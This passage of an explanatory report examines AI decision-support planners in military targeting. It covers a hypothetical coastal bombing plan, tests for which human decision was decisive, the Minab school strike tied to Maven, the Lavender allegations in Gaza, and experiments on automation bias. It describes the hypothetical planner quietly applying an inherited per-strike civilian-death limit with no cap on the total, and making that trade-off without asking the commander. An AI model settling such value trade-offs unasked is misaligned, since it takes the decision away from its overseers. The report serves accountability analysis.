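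- **Legal characterization:** a fuel station that supplies the launch trucks may be a military objective, while one that supplies only local drivers is not. A person's phone contact with a launch crew does not by itself make that person a lawful target.
- **Individuation:** the staff has to establish that the depot is this building and not the warehouse next to it.

A planner can help with all of these and may do some of them better than a tired analyst. For example, it can compare images from different dates within seconds. How much of the work officers may leave to it is unsettled, and Blanchard and Bruun treat this as an open legal question for both decision support systems and autonomous weapons. An assessor can ask whether a check was "feasible". In the coastal operation, the officers could open a file with images for each target, so it would be hard to argue that looking at the images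 was not feasible, unless the commander had left them no time.

A planner raises fewer difficulties than an autonomous weapon about when humans can verify targets. Sari argues that verification has to concern the actual person or object under attack, so an operator who sends a weapon to look for a category of targets cannot finish verifying them before launch. Sari nevertheless reads the International Committee of the Red Cross as suggesting that the operator must. When a planner names each building in advance, humans can complete the verification before any weapon is launched. They still have to keep it up to date, since Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

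### Proportionality, one attack at a time

The proportionality rule is also part of Article 57. It compares the expected civilian harm with the "concrete and direct" military advantage of an attack, not of a war or a campaign. One practical reason is that a pilot or duty officer can estimate what one strike will do and call it off, but no single officer knows in advance how much harm a campaign will do. Testing each attack also prevents a commander from excusing a reckless strike by pointing to many careful ones.

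With a planner, though, the staff has a forecast for the whole plan. Both coastal plans were forecast to cause about one civilian death for every twenty targets, so they differ only in their totals, not in average harm per target. One plan would kill 150 more civilians than the other and raise the chance of success from 70 to 90 percent. People who review the strikes one by one never have to decide whether the higher chance of success justifies the additional deaths.

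The planner's own settings had the same defect. They limited expected civilian deaths to five per strike but set no limit on the total, so the planner would have accepted a plan with 18,000 expected civilian deaths spread evenly over 3,600 strikes.

The military advantage is also hard to assess strike by strike. Destroying one road junction achieves almost nothing if the trucks can take another road, so the advantage comes from destroying many. When they joined the protocol, Britain and several other states declared that they understand the advantage to mean that of the attack "considered as a whole". This makes sense for a coordinated strike on several junctions. But if a staff counts the advantage of all the junctions together, it has to count the deaths at all of them too. Otherwise it compares the benefit of hundreds of strikes with the harm of one. The treaty does not define how much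 bombing counts as a single attack, though three days of it across a district hardly would.

Other parts of Article 57 cover some of what this test leaves out. The first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, which include more than attacks. Another paragraph says that when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. That rule does not clearly settle the choice between the two coastal plans, because a 70 percent chance and a 90 percent chance may not count as a similar advantage.

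The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack is more promising. The planner needed about forty minutes to produce a third plan with a limit on total deaths, and the commander had three days. An assessor could fairly conclude that asking for this plan was feasible.

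## Finding the decision that settled who would be struck

Suppose the coastal commander chose the larger plan. On the second night a crew bombs a road junction, and the blast kills three people in a passing car. The crew released the bomb, an officer had approved the junction as a target, the planner had proposed it after a simulation, and the commander had accepted the plan that contained it. Article 57 places duties on everyone who planned or decided upon the attack, but it does not rank their choices. An assessor usually also wants to identify the decisive decision, the one whose maker has the main duty to justify the harm. People who have studied targeting disagree widely about which decision that is.

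### From the order to fire back to the design

The most familiar answer is the final order to fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the advocacy group Article 36 with making human control over individual attacks central to the debate. The best argument for this answer is that until the order is given, nobody has been hurt and every earlier choice can still be reversed. Whoever gives the order may also have the newest information, for instance that a bus has just stopped at the junction.

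Davidovic looks at the earlier work that leads to a target being nominated. In her view, combining and analyzing the data often determines "why target X was hit rather than target Y". She compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. There would have been no charge if the prosecutor hadn't signed the papers, but Davidovic argues that the police officer's omission is the main explanation for it. The comparison works well for an approving officer who sees only a name and a score, but less well for the coastal officers. They could open a file with images of each target, while the prosecutor had no way of seeing the video.

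The plan, with its thresholds for evidence and civilian harm, may also have settled who would be struck. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that armed forces may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, as long as humans make the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Those decisions come before any person or machine has picked a particular target. Thresholds can matter just as much. Article 36's *Targeting People* (2019) asks how much evidence it would take to overturn the presumption that a person is a civilian and therefore protected from attack. In the larger coastal plan, if a threshold of ten calls a month to a launch crew put 40 people on the list and a threshold of three put 400 on it, whoever chose three exposed 360 more people to attack without considering any of them individually.

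Developers make some of these choices when they design the system. Blanchard and Bruun note that developers may have to settle general types of target long before anyone deploys the software. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock 2023) reports on an expert panel about the consequences, where Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross gave the example of forces that target men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area. That is not a lawful basis for an attack, and an algorithm that learns to target this way repeats the unlawful practice. A designer who overlooks this affects every operation that uses the system. But the designer of the coastal planner knew nothing of this district or this junction. Davidovic adds that when an agent sets its own subgoals and changes them as it goes, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's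 may explain much of the outcome.

### Ekelhof's account of targeting practice

There may be no single decision to find. Merel Ekelhof, then a legal researcher in Amsterdam, argues this in *Autonomous weapons* (2018) by following an F-16 pilot on a routine mission. She based her work on interviews and conversations with more than fifty people who had targeting experience.

A pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before takeoff he receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the expected collateral damage, the recommended bombs and a weather forecast. He will probably never see the compound. He flies within range, the bomb's computer suggests the best time to release it, and he presses a switch. The bomb then uses satellite signals to steer itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyze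 the law at any point.

Article 36, quoted by Ekelhof, has said that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. So even the group most associated with control over individual attacks does not think a human firing the weapon is enough, and wants the person who orders the attack to understand it. Ekelhof points out that one could still defend the pilot's act as a real decision, because the pilot expects a particular effect on a target he has been told about.

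Other people, most of them at headquarters, chose the compound. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO prepares a planned attack. The alliance's council first approves broad sets of targets, such as air defenses or supply depots. Analysts study how the enemy's systems depend on one another and pick out candidates. The staff then checks whether the intelligence on each candidate is correct, whether an attack would be lawful and whether it would serve the commander's aims. It also considers what would happen if nobody attacked the target. A working group reviews the results several times, and a board that includes legal and political advisers discusses them with the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each target. Sari describes one more step in the doctrine, in which the crew must confirm that the object is the target on the list before attacking it.

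An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is intelligence work. She does not vouch for the figure, but she considers intelligence often decisive. She concludes that many people, and sometimes technologies, share control over an attack, so there is no ultimate decision such as the pull of a trigger. She would rather ask how the organization as a whole keeps control of its critical decisions. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a similar view, in which human control consists of the structures that people create to manage the conduct of war.

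Ekelhof's account rests on much better evidence about daily practice than the other answers do, although it mainly concerns attacks that Western forces had time to plan. It is less helpful on who has to justify the result. She herself describes a meeting where one person hears the advice and then approves or rejects a particular target, so one person still made the decision, even though many people prepared it.

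### Five tests and where they disagree

The rival answers rely on different tests of what makes a decision decisive, though their supporters rarely spell them out. An assessor can apply five:

1. **Last act:** who took the last step that the harm required?
2. **Difference:** whose different choice would have changed the outcome?
3. **Particular target:** who turned a general aim into this person or object?
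4. **Veto:** who could still have stopped the attack?
5. **Authority:** who had the authority to commit force?

In the F-16 mission, the pilot acted last, analysts found the compound, and the commander had the authority. The difference test is harder to apply. If the pilot had refused, another pilot would probably have flown the next night. If one analyst had reported that a hospital had moved into the compound, the staff would probably have dropped the target.

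Different orders can leave the choice of target to the pilot. If a commander tells a pilot to attack any fuel truck on a certain road after midnight, the pilot both picks the particular truck and acts last, while the commander keeps the authority. This pilot has far more to explain than the one who bombed the compound, although both did little more than press a switch at the end.

Sometimes nobody passes the difference test. If two analysts independently nominate the same depot, it would still have been on the list if either one had left it out. In Davidovic's example, two people pass, since the police officer and the prosecutor could each have prevented the charge. This is why she thinks a person's judgment must form part of the explanation for the harm, and that it is not enough that the harm would not have happened without them.

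The veto test can pick out people who didn't choose any target. A duty lawyer with the power to halt any strike could have stopped every attack that night, so the test picks her out even if she was asleep and never saw the list. She may have neglected her duty, but she didn't decide that anyone should be struck.

Authority exists at several levels. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* states that the commander ultimately decides whether to use an autonomous weapon in a particular operation. But the government that sent the commander to war also had authority to commit force, and it may never have heard of the coastal district. The test is useful only if the assessor first identifies which use of force the authority covered.

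### Applying the tests to the coastal operation

The table applies the tests to three questions about the coastal operation: why a crew struck a missile depot that was in both plans, why a crew struck the road junction that was only in the larger plan, and why the operation had 3,600 targets instead of 600.

| Test | A depot in both plans | A junction only in the larger plan | 3,600 targets instead of 600 |
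|---|---|---|---|
| Last act | The crew | The crew | The commander, by accepting the larger plan |
| Difference | The approving officer; the choice of plan changed nothing | The approving officer, and the commander through the choice of plan | The commander |
| Particular target | The analyst who had entered the depot in a database, or the planner that took it from there | The planner, after a simulation fell short | Nobody, because the choice concerned a whole list |
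| Veto | The commander, the approving officer and the crew | The commander, the approving officer and the crew | The commander; officers and crews could stop only single strikes |
| Authority | The commander, and the officer to whom he delegated approval | The commander, and the officer to whom he delegated approval | The commander |

For the depot, the tests point to several people. The commander's choice of plan is irrelevant there, because either plan would have led to the strike. For the number of targets, almost every test points to the commander. Choosing the smaller plan would have removed 3,000 targets and 150 expected civilian deaths in a single decision. An officer who deleted fifty junctions would have left 2,950 of the added targets in place. If the planner replaced each deleted junction with the next best one, the deletions would change which junctions were hit but not how many.

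The table omits the copied limit of five expected civilian deaths per strike. A limit of two might have removed targets from both lists, but nobody in the coastal operation had chosen five. The commander had the authority to change the limit but perhaps did not know it existed. An assessor should look for inherited settings like this, because they can affect thousands of strikes without appearing in any record of who approved what.

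Much of the disagreement between the tests disappears once the assessor says exactly what needs explaining about the three deaths. If the car was visible for a minute before the crew released the bomb, the crew has to explain why it went ahead. If no military truck had ever used the junction, the question is why the planner proposed it and why the officer approved it. If the junction was a sound target and the crew could not have seen the car, the complaint is that the commander, in choosing between the plans, accepted 180 expected deaths for too small an extra chance of success.

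Davidovic is probably right that the planner's data and simulation explain why a crew bombed this junction and not the next one along the road. But they do not fully explain why the operation targeted junctions at all. The commander chose between two plans with their forecasts in front of him, so his judgment is part of the explanation, even if the forecasts were wrong.

### The problem of many hands

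Political theorists met a similar difficulty in government long before AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected two common solutions, holding whoever is at the top responsible and holding the organization as a whole responsible, because he argued that both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether that person had acted voluntarily.

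Ekelhof observes that many people share control, but Thompson's argument counts against concluding too quickly from this that no particular person has to justify the harm. It also counts against blaming the commander for everything because of his rank. The coastal commander has to justify the larger plan because he chose it when a smaller one was available. He would have much less to explain if an analyst had placed a depot in the wrong street, unless he had reason to doubt the database.

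Under the difference test, almost anyone in a large operation could excuse themselves by saying that the strike would have happened without them. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it. His example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that a single crew made hardly any difference to the destruction. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, the crews would have had nothing to answer for.

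By this reasoning, the crew that bombed the junction cannot excuse itself by saying that another crew would have done so, nor can the officer who approved the target say that the planner would only have found a similar one. Kutz's principle can show that the officer and the crew have something to answer for, but not whose part was greatest, and the decisive decision remains the commander's. The planner does not take part intentionally in Kutz's sense, so its share of the work does not make it another participant who could take some of the blame.

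Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. When many people contribute to an outcome, there is a void if none of them is responsible for it, and responsibility is fragmented if at least some of the responsible people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the deaths at the junction looks mostly fragmented, because the commander has to answer for the scale of the bombing and the officer for approving this particular place. The copied limit of five deaths comes closer to a void. It may not be one, because somebody presumably had the job of checking the planner's settings, but the assessor would have to establish who.

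### The objection that staffs have always prepared the lists

A commander might say that none of this is new, since human staffs have always prepared target lists and commanders have always approved targets they did not find themselves. Ekelhof's research gives this objection considerable support. In her account, most of the work happens before the commander sees a target, and the pilot may know little more than its coordinates. She also mentions programs already in use in 2018 that estimated collateral damage and the effects of weapons. Human staffs also don't always judge carefully. U.S. Air Force doctrine, which she quotes, warns that people caught up in the daily routine can lose sight of the objectives and fall into "blind target servicing".

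The usual reply is that staff members judge what they recommend and the commander can question them. He can ask an analyst why a junction is on the list and whether ambulances use it. The analyst may have considered this already, or may realize during the conversation that nobody has. Davison argued on the 2023 panel that an algorithm's output is never equivalent to a human legal judgment. A program that detects the shape of a tank, for example, does not determine whether attacking that tank at that moment is lawful.

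A commander can question a planner that runs on a language model, so the ability to question an analyst is a weaker argument for human staff than it seems. The planner would answer at once, and its log might be more complete than an analyst's memory. The more important difference is that an analyst can raise a doubt that nobody asked about, or refuse to put the junction forward. A programmer could make the planner flag junctions near hospitals, but someone would have to think of hospitals first. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than humans do. If they are right about weapons, a low error rate may not be enough to justify replacing a staff that can refuse.

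How much AI changes also depends on the task. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer on the same panel, said that when software detects objects in satellite images, the people who later use the results can catch its errors. He said there is "significantly less human buffer" when a machine selects actions. So the objection is largely right about a program that counts trucks for an analyst, but much less convincing about a planner that finds the trucks, ranks them and selects the roads for bombing too.

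Another panelist, Jurriaan van Diggelen, recommended that such systems show the advantages and drawbacks of several courses of action, so that users take a more critical view. He thought the systems could calculate safety or the chance of success but should leave the trade-off between them to people. The coastal planner partly met this standard by offering two plans with a forecast for each. But it had already made one such trade-off by treating "little civilian harm" as a limit on each strike and not on the total. A good human staff would probably have asked the commander which he meant.

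It may not always be possible to say whether a person or the software made a choice. Woodcock reports that Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher on the panel, doubted that anyone can separate the influence of humans and machines on such decisions. If an analyst corrects the planner's list and the planner then ranks it again, both have shaped the final order. The assessor can still establish who saw the result and accepted it.

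Another problem with the objection is that human staffs work slowly. Ekelhof reports that analyzing an enemy's systems can take many months, and that NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against the Islamic State that they could easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Such a staff could hardly have offered the coastal commander 3,600 targets by evening. A shortage of analysts would have limited the bombing even if nobody had decided how much was too much, whereas a commander with an AI planner has to set that limit himself.

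## Tracing the decisions behind the Minab school strike

Most records of the strike on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, are secret, unlike those of the invented coastal operation, which an assessor can see in full. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during school hours. US forces had fired them by mistake, according to a preliminary military finding that officials described to The New York Times (2026). The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a programmed location, so the attack did not require an autonomous weapon. Software may still have influenced which building the missiles hit, because US planners were using Maven to prepare targets.

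Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission found that at least 156 people died, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the conflict research group Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168, having identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In March, the UN human rights chief cited a reported 168 deaths, according to OHCHR (2026), and Iranian officials cited at least 175, according to The New York Times.

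The highest figure comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. But the Associated Press, in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, writes that state media reported 168 deaths in all, so the total of 182 may be a mistake. Airwars' count has the best support because the group publishes the names of the dead.

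### From a naval base to a missile launch

In the list below, "established" means physical evidence or a named official supports the main point of a step. "Reported" means the step depends on unnamed officials, and "disputed" means the accounts conflict.

1. **The building becomes a school (established).** A satellite image from 2013 shows the building and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in one compound. Images from three years later show a fence between them and a separate entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Later changes included a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls in blue and pink. It is not clear exactly when the school opened.
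2. **The military classification stays (reported).** US intelligence had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility, and the entry in the main target database did not change when the building did. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, as The Decoder notes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.
3. **An analyst notices (reported).** In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site seemed to have become a school, but used a digital tool that had no link to the target database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years without updating the database, according to press reports that two dozen senators summarized in a July letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).
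4. **The imagery is old (reported).** The Decoder, citing The New York Times, gives its age as seven years. If that is right, the pictures date from about 2019, when the fence was already there. Old pictures alone would then not explain the mistake, because a careful analyst could have seen the change in them.
5. **Commanders bypass warnings (reported).** Central Command, the US headquarters running the war, created the coordinates from data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. The software for developing targets displayed warnings that some of the intelligence was badly out of date. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. It is unclear whether any warning concerned this building in particular.
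6. **Maven recommends the site (disputed).** Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, however, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.
7. **Vetting (disputed).** Commanders can order an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it used this step is unknown. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, which is an argument that someone did it but not evidence.
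8. **People approve the target (reported).** Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site, and their confidence in the military classification stayed high, according to The New Indian Express, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Nobody has publicly named the person who gave the final approval. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the decision, but he was giving his own assessment.
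9. **The launch (established).** A verified video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only party to the war that uses the missile. UN investigators found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as Shalev reports. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

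### Blaming the analysts, the software or the state

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor less than three weeks after the strike, faulted the people who compile target lists. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, thought the compound was probably on a list that the US had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the site again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school.

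Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, published in September, also starts from the outdated entry but adds reasons why nobody caught the error. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and some expected the system to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in them, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both descriptions are accurate, those staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think it had promised. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

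The inquiry also looked at staff cuts at Central Command, whose team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to implement its civilian-harm policy, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

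These two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Albergotti mainly explains how a false entry got into the database, and Bloomberg mainly explains how it went uncorrected until the launch. Even their disagreement about Maven may be partly about wording. If the system took a naval site from an old list and placed it among the targets for the first day, one official could say that Maven had recommended it and another could say that analysts had chosen it years before. Both accounts also rely on unnamed sources whose interests are unknown. A commander has reason to blame the software or the agency that supplied the data, and an official who favors wider use of AI has reason to blame the analysts.

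The accounts also differ on how much time there was to review targets. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the collapse of negotiations with Iran left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The senators pointed out that the administration had planned the war for weeks. This difference doesn't matter much for the classification, because someone could have corrected it at any point after 2019.

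A comparable error happened in 1999, long before Maven existed. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people. A false record and misplaced trust can therefore cause such a mistake without AI, as the officials who spoke to The New York Times in March suggested. But the embassy case does not rule out that Maven made the mistake in Minab more likely.

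The UN mission examined whether the United States had broken the law and largely left it to others to determine which part of the process failed. In September it reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Under the law of armed conflict, such an attack is still indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, and the mission found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

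*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as considering the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and finding that the US had acted recklessly. Recklessness here means that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. If commanders did bypass warnings about old data, this would support the finding, but only if the warnings showed a risk at this site, not just somewhere on the list. Shalev notes that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding.

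According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the military inquiry to The New York Times and CNN did not mention him. If the mission is right, someone may have chosen the building because of the commander rather than an old database entry, and most of the explanation above would need revision.

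### What the five tests pick out

The crew that launched the missiles acted last. Like the F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's account, they probably knew the target only as a set of coordinates, so they may have had no way to discover the error.

The intelligence staff who kept the building in the database as a naval facility and the Central Command officers who turned that entry into coordinates both meet the test of having chosen the particular target. Whether Maven also meets it depends on what "recommended" meant. If the system moved the site from a long list into the first day's attacks, its ranking helped determine that missiles would hit this building on a morning when children were in class. If it only displayed a target that officers had already scheduled, it does not meet the test.

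Many people pass the difference test. The strike might not have happened if the analyst's tool had been linked to the database, if a reviewer had compared two photographs, or if a commander had acted on the warnings. It is harder to say what would have happened without Maven. The staff could have taken the same entry from the database by hand, but they would have worked more slowly and might not have reached this site on the first day.

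Any of the reviewers could have questioned the target, and some presumably could have stopped the strike. The veto test misses the civilian-harm specialists because they never saw the site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut their team, according to a Politico report that Military Times cites, so their absence also resulted from a decision. He had probably never heard of the school, but the cut weakened a check that might have caught errors at many sites.

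The commander who approved the target had authority over the strike, as did those above him who ordered the opening attack. The size of that attack determined how much attention each target could receive.

If Cohen's sources are right, the decision to bypass the warnings is the most likely to have been decisive. The commanders who made it had the authority to delay the strikes, could have changed the outcome and had reason to doubt the data. The analysts who left the entry uncorrected made a serious mistake, but they did not decide to attack based on it. This conclusion would be much weaker if the warnings covered so many targets that the commanders could learn almost nothing from them about any one target. Even then, the commanders would have to explain why they accepted an unknown number of errors to start on time.

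### The unpublished inquiry

A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted his report in April. A US official told Cohen that the delay since then came from the need to look further into failures that went back years. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review of the evidence that normally follows a notable strike. The same official said the inquiry replaced that review. President Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report".

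Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports that in mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure* reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which gives them the power to investigate the Pentagon. They take over in January. Iran has filed legal proceedings in the United States and several European countries, according to *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* in the Tehran Times, an Iranian outlet. The Pentagon appears not to have released the report by early December.

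Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven found, ranked or merely displayed the site, what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long anyone looked at this target, or whether the person who approved it knew about the warnings. The logs and interview records could settle most of these questions, but Central Command has given only a handful of officers access to the interviews.

Even a complete report on Minab would cover only one target. To learn whether Maven made such errors more or less common, investigators would have to check the other targets from that day, including those where nobody has reported a mistake.

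## Testing whether human approval was a real decision

Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders reportedly all reviewed the school in Minab before missiles hit it. A record of approvals therefore proves little by itself. An approval counts as a decision only if the approver could have found out that something was wrong with the target and refused to approve it.

### What an approver needs

An approving officer needs enough time for the checks each target requires. Checking a launcher photographed an hour ago in an empty field may take two minutes, while checking a person whose phone was in contact with a launch crew may take a day. Most review software can log when an officer opens and closes a file, but the average time can mislead. An officer who averages six minutes may have spent an hour on each of a few targets and ten seconds on each of the rest. If easy and difficult targets all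 took about the same time, the officer was probably not examining them.

The approving officer also needs evidence that does not come from the planner. If the screen shows only a name and a score, the officer can only agree with the score or guess. Logs can record whether officers opened the images and intelligence reports behind a target. If they approved hundreds of targets without opening anything, they had no independent basis for approval, even if the evidence was easily available.

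Evidence is little use unless the approver understands what the planner is recommending and why. In the coastal operation, an image could confirm that the target was a road junction, but not that bombing it would help to stop the launches. Poor understanding is harder to find in records. One sign is that officers' written reasons repeat the planner's text word for word. Another is that the approval rate stayed the same after a data feed failed. Interviews may reveal more, because an officer who made a real decision can usually say what would have changed it.

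Finally, the approver must be free to refuse. Approvers have little freedom if approval takes one click while rejection requires a form and a call to a superior, or if the commander has promised 1,200 strikes by morning. Assessors should look for quotas in orders, rejections that superiors overturned, and deleted targets that reappeared in the next version of the list. They should also check whether the software allowed refusal at all. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's process for acquiring software and found no fixed mechanism to verify, before a program leaves the planning phase, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible.

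The rejection rate is the easiest figure to obtain, but it is easy to misread. If officers rejected one target in a thousand, either the list was excellent or nobody was checking it. A second team can help determine which by slowly examining a random sample of approved targets. The staff can also add a few false targets to the review queue, with a block that prevents any strike on them, and count how many the officers catch.

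### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known allegation of empty approval concerns two systems that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates people. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation with the news site Local Call, reported that an AI system was generating more potential targets than ever before and that the military had loosened its limits on expected civilian casualties.

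The magazine's reporter Yuval Abraham (2024) then described the second system in *‘Lavender’*, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, they said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and that its list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point. Israeli intelligence knew that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. In the passage that Longreads (2024) republished, a source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was male. Early in the war, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence. Abraham also reported that in the first weeks the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

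If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught women whom Lavender had marked, but it would have missed every man Lavender had wrongly marked as a fighter, even if the check had taken two minutes. The allegation therefore concerns the lack of evidence at least as much as the lack of time.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account, telling The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify operatives or to predict whether a person was one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage. It also denied having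 any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In November 2023, however, it had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

The two accounts conflict directly on whether software scored people. They conflict less on the review, because the military mostly described what its rules require, while Abraham's sources described what officers did. Both descriptions could be true if officers under pressure ignored the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

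Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but added that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a later Washington Post investigation and say the reports that reviews took seconds are probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, much of the responsibility shifts from the reviewing officer to whoever set that level. The logs would resolve much of this disagreement, since they could show how long officers took and which files they opened.

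### Experiments on following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject the output despite good reason to rely on it. Experiments can measure both because the researchers know the right answer, but in a war people may not learn it until later.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, an adviser presented as either an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong. People could change their answer after seeing it,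 and did so 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more likely to trust its advice. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

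The results were more alarming when people had less information. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change the answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

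When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. Their accuracy in those cases was 53.8 percent in the laboratory and 41.3 percent online, which is worse than chance. Their initial answers overall had been 72.1 and 65.0 percent accurate. Because people's first answers were usually right, a robot that disagreed was usually wrong. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they never learned how often.

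It can be reasonable to defer to a second opinion about something one has barely seen. The experiment's participants were most like a reviewer who has only a faint impression of the target and cannot look again. Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

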